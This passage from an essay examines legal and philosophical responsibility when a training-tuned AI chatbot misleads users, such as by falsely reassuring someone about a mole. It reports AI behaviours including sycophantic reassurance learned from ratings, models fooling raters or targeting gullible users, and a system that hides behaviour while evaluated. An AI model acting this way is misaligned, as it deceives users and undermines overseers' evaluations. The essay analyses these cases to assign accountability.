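where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of harm without it and $L$ is the size of the harm. Courts rarely calculate these figures, but the formula shows how new knowledge can change who is at fault.

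Suppose a developer could spend \$100,000 to test whether training has made a chatbot's false reassurances more convincing and to fix the problem if it has. Left unfixed, the problem would cause users \$2 million of harm. Before anyone had reported such effects, a careful developer might have put the chance of the problem at 1%. The expected harm was then \$20,000, so skipping the test was reasonable. If published research raises the chance to 20%, the expected harm is \$400,000 and skipping the test is negligent, even though the model and the harm it would cause are the same.

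The robot hand example became public in 2017, followed by the experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues in 2024, and OpenAI's explanation of its sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025. Developers who train on ratings today therefore can't easily claim that the problem was unforeseeable.

Chandna and colleagues' critique of Wen and colleagues' experiment weakens this argument somewhat. If the original effect came from an unusual set-up, a developer with a better set-up has less reason to expect the same effect. But the developer still has reason to run a test that takes fairly few resources, even if the danger is unproven.

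A company that tests whether training has selected for misleading outputs, finds that it has, and releases the model anyway is in a worse position than one that never tested. If responsibility depended only on what a company actually knew, companies would have a reason not to test. Holding them to what a reasonable developer would have known removes much of that incentive.

### Assessing manipulation without the designer's intent

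*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) provides a way to assess manipulation that a system's designers did not intend. The assessment considers incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. One way to find such incentives is to draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's action to its reward that passes through the person. The chatbot's answer affects what the user believes about the mole, and that belief affects the rating, so the chatbot has an incentive to change the belief. A model may not have learned to act on such an incentive, since training may have been too short or the data too limited.

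Carroll and colleagues use *intent* to mean the system's intent, not the designer's. A system has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They don't mean this as a claim about minds, and they stress that it does not absolve designers of responsibility.

*Covertness* is the extent to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour or beliefs. The user with the mole knows the answer comes from a chatbot, but probably doesn't know that training favoured answers that made people feel better.

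To measure harm, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The false reassurance about the mole made a great difference if the user was about to call a doctor, but none if the user would have ignored the mole anyway.

Carroll and colleagues are unsure whether a definition of manipulation should require intent. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition without it might include a system that did something covert and harmful once, by chance, while trying out different actions. The functional accounts of deception exclude chance without requiring intent, because they classify behaviour by why it persisted.

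The framework can also be applied to the company. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that human manipulators need not be aware that they intend to manipulate. They need only intend to achieve an aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. A company that is determined to raise its chatbot's thumbs-up rate, and doesn't care what the chatbot says to do so, fits that description fairly well.

A definition of deception that requires intent can exclude cases it was meant to cover. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, propose defining AI deception as an intentional act by the system, and they give the robot hand as an example of the problem. But the account of intent they cite requires a system to be able to recognize when the outcome happens and to predict that its action will cause it. Nothing suggests that the robot could recognize that a rater had been fooled,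 so the example probably doesn't meet their own definition.

### Defining deception by responsibility

Another proposal, from a debate about doctors, makes responsibility part of the definition of deception. Doug Hardman had described deception in medicine as introducing or sustaining a patient's false belief, without mentioning intention. In one of his cases, an acupuncturist sincerely tells a patient that disrupted "vital energy" is causing his back pain. She relies on research that isn't credible by the standards of modern medicine, so she may be deceiving him without meaning to.

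Colgrove (2022), in *Deception, intention and clinical practice*, objects that this definition has absurd results. A patient with diabetes might think that if his doctor tells him to monitor his blood sugar, this proves that all doctors work for the drug companies. A doctor who gives this good advice sustains the patient's false belief, but nobody would call that deception. Colgrove concludes that deception requires intention.

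Hardman (2023), in *Unintentional deception still deceives*, accepts that the definition was too broad but would narrow it by requiring responsibility rather than intention. The doctor presumably isn't responsible for the patient's conspiracy theory, while the acupuncturist may be responsible for passing on a claim she should have checked. By this definition, the chatbot's developer would have deceived its users if it was responsible for their false beliefs, whether or not it wanted them to have any.

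This fits the common feeling that "we didn't mean to" is a poor excuse from someone who should have known better. But if responsibility is part of what makes something deception, we would have to show that someone is responsible before calling it deception, and the word would then add little. On this view, the same training, producing the same answers, could also become deceptive when somebody publishes a paper about its effects.

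Colgrove offers a simpler alternative. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics just to get home on time, without caring what the patient believes, may not be deceiving anyone but can still be to blame, and the same is true of a careless developer.

### Legal rules that require intent and rules that don't

The law already has several rules about misleading people, and they differ in what they require the speaker to have known or intended.

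#### Deceit

The tort of deceit, or fraud, comes closest to the traditional definition of deception. (A tort is a wrong for which the injured person can sue.) Under the English decision *Derry v Peek* (1889), a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, doesn't believe it, or is reckless about whether it is true. Recklessness would cover Thomas Carson's man who has no idea whether the bridge is safe. The speaker must also have intended the listener to act on the statement.

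Science-Based Medicine quotes an American court that found evidence of a "conscious, deliberate scheme to deceive the public" by tobacco companies about the dangers of smoking. The mole case involved no such scheme. The user can't sue the model, and nobody at either company had any belief about this user's skin. A claim for deceit would probably fail unless a company knew that its chatbot gave false reassurance and kept offering the chatbot for people to rely on.

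#### Negligent misrepresentation

Negligent misrepresentation requires carelessness rather than dishonesty. In the United States, the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of the case law, has one rule for financial losses from careless information supplied to guide business transactions. It has a separate rule for physical harm to people who reasonably relied on carelessly given false information, and this rule fits the mole example fairly well.

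In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because its chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal made the airline compensate him and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It didn't have to decide whether the chatbot intended anything.

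In 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case about a different kind of falsehood, brought by the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong and partly because Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. The journalist hadn't believed the claim, whereas the user in the mole case believed and acted on what the chatbot said.

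#### Consumer protection

American law on deceptive business practices generally doesn't require intent. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and concerns something that would affect their decisions. Carroll and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar Lauren Willis, add that courts still treat proof of intent as important evidence.

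Willis also points out that personalized messages make such laws harder to apply. Everyone who sees a billboard sees the same claim, so a court can ask how a reasonable person would understand it. A chatbot may give each user a different answer, and the company may be unable to track them all. The evidence might have to be a sample of conversations showing that the chatbot often gives false reassurance about symptoms.

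### The European Union's prohibition

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour. The prohibition applies only if the distortion appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

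The word "effect" means that the AI Act's prohibition can apply even if nobody wanted the result. "Purposefully" seems to require intent, and grammatically it could apply to both "manipulative" and "deceptive". The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* treat deceptive techniques as a separate category, to which "purposefully" does not apply. Even for manipulative techniques, the guidelines define the word broadly enough to include those that "objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice.

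According to the guidelines, a system may learn manipulative techniques during training because people can be "gamed" when their feedback is the reward. The prohibition covers this whether or not the provider intended it. A system may also learn deceptive techniques simply because they improve its performance. One of the guidelines' examples is a system that suspends unwanted behaviour while under evaluation, much as Charles Ofria's simulated organisms did.

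They also make an exception for incidental manipulative behaviour if the provider has taken appropriate measures against likely harm. A system that incidentally makes things up may not count as deceptive either, especially if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health.

#### Applying it to the mole

The chatbot's false information led the user to put off seeing a doctor and caused serious harm. It is difficult to determine whether the falsehood was incidental. If the model lacked the relevant medical knowledge, it probably was. If training had made the model reassure people often because reassurance pleased those who believed it, the falsehood looks more like a learned technique.

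This is close to the selected-effect account's distinction between a function and a side effect. Regulators could ask for evidence of how the developer's reward model scored false reassurances and honest warnings. A health app would have trouble relying on the exception for made-up answers anyway, because health is one of the sensitive areas.

The guidelines give a comparable example of a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes some of them into dangerous exercise. This would break the law even if the provider didn't intend it, and the fine could be up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the fine doesn't compensate the user, whose claim for damages would depend on other laws, such as the EU's rules on defective products.

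The prohibition may not reach many such cases. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the guidelines are non-binding and the EU's Court of Justice has the last word. According to the guidelines, the prohibitions should be read narrowly because the fines are so high. The requirement of significant harm also excludes many everyday falsehoods, such as a wrong claim about a television screen. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that the Act is unlikely to prevent harm that builds up over many seemingly insignificant conversations.

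According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, the Act exempts research and development before a system goes on the market. That exemption would presumably cover experiments with simulated users, but a company that trains on its customers' reactions has already put a model on the market.

### Risky agents without intentions

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that legal rules that don't depend on intent should be extended to AI in general. It compares an AI program to an agent that acts for a person or company but has no intentions of its own. If the law required intent, a company that used such a program could be immune from liability for acts that would have had consequences if an employee had done them.

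When an AI program misleads people without intending to, the law could assign responsibility in two ways. It could presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do. Or it could ignore intentions and hold the people who designed, trained and used the program to a standard of reasonable care. Both approaches have precedents. Contract law, for example, interprets someone's words as a reasonable person would understand them, whatever the speaker secretly meant.

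According to Ayres and Balkin, when the law requires proof of a guilty state of mind in speech cases, it does so mainly to avoid frightening people out of saying things that are true or useful. An American public figure who sues for defamation must therefore show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give a program the same protection, because it has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence.

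They also hold that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a person with an AI. If a clinic's nurse tells a patient that a mole is harmless, the law compares that statement with what a reasonable nurse would have said. A clinic that replaces the nurse with a chatbot should have to meet the same standard. The principle is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which may have replaced a search engine, a friend or nothing at all.

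Some think a language model that makes false statements is more like a badly designed product than a careless journalist. On this view, its designers would have to choose training material carefully, test for problems, filter harmful output and keep the system up to date. They would also have to warn users, but a warning would not excuse a poor design. A reward that favours comforting falsehoods would naturally count as a design defect.

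#### Objections

Although a program has no fear of lawsuits, its developer can restrict what it says to avoid them. If every false reassurance leads to a lawsuit, companies may make their chatbots refuse medical questions, including those from people who can't afford a doctor. Ayres and Balkin answer a related argument about listeners' rights by noting that the law does not excuse defamation because people wanted to hear it. A stronger reply is that negligence law requires only reasonable care, so a developer that had tested its model properly would not be liable for every mistake.

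This reply works less well for the other remedy, the presumption of intent. A chatbot that answers 10 million medical questions and falsely reassures one user in 100,000 will mislead about 100 people. The developer can be almost certain of this in advance, even if the chatbot is more reliable than most doctors. If the law presumed that the program intended all foreseeable consequences, it might treat each of those errors as a deliberate lie. Negligence seems the better remedy here.

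The starting assumption that AI programs have no intentions may also become less true. Ayres and Balkin limit it to the programs "we currently have", and models have improved a good deal since 2024. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional, without making the AI a legal person. They apply their approach to wrongful-death claims against a chatbot provider. If a model does plan around what its listener believes, a rule that ignores this would treat it the same as a model that misleads only out of habit. That may not matter for compensating the victim, but it matters more for deciding how dangerous the model is and what its developer should have noticed.

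The comparison with agents also assumes that the agent acts for a person or company. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that this assumption can fail. For two thousand years, corporations, Hindu idols and other nonhuman legal persons have acted through human officeholders whom a court could find and question, but AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human in that position. This is a serious problem for anonymously released software, but less so for a company's health app.

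Members of the US Congress are also considering liability. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in early December 2026, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The act might not help the user with the mole, who dealt with the model directly and so may not count as a third party.

### Dividing the responsibility

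The earlier users whose thumbs-ups trained the model helped cause the harm, but it is hard to see what they did wrong. They were saying that they liked an answer, not certifying it as medical advice, and most of them probably didn't know that their ratings would be used for training. Hired raters have a greater duty to be careful, since accuracy is part of their job. But the developer decides how much time they get and what they can see, and even the careful evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study missed many errors.

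The app company has a larger share of the responsibility. It chose to offer the model for health questions, and it could have tested it on common symptoms or had it refer people with certain symptoms to a doctor. If the developer had warned against medical use, the app company would bear most of the fault. The developer would bear more if it had advertised the model for health apps and kept quiet about its training. Ayres and Balkin similarly hold that each company's duty depends on its part in producing the system.

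Ordinary people also seem ready to blame whoever deploys a system. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, participants read about a robot that concealed something in a rented home. When asked who else had deceived anyone, 111 named the property's owner or manager and only 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. In another scenario, however, three-quarters of participants named nobody besides the robot.

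The user may bear some responsibility too. Many American states reduce a person's damages by their share of the fault. If a court set the loss at \$100,000 and found the user 20% at fault for relying on an app's answer about a mole, the user would get \$80,000. Ayres and Balkin think people who publish a model's claims about others should check those claims first. But someone asking about their own mole has fewer ways to check the answer, and may be using the app because they can't easily see a doctor.

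It would also be odd to blame users more as the model gets better at convincing them. If training has made a false answer more persuasive, believing it is less careless than before. This applies even more to vulnerable users, such as the gullible simulated ones that Williams and colleagues' model learned to single out. A developer whose training taught a model to target such users could hardly argue that a more sensible user would not have listened.
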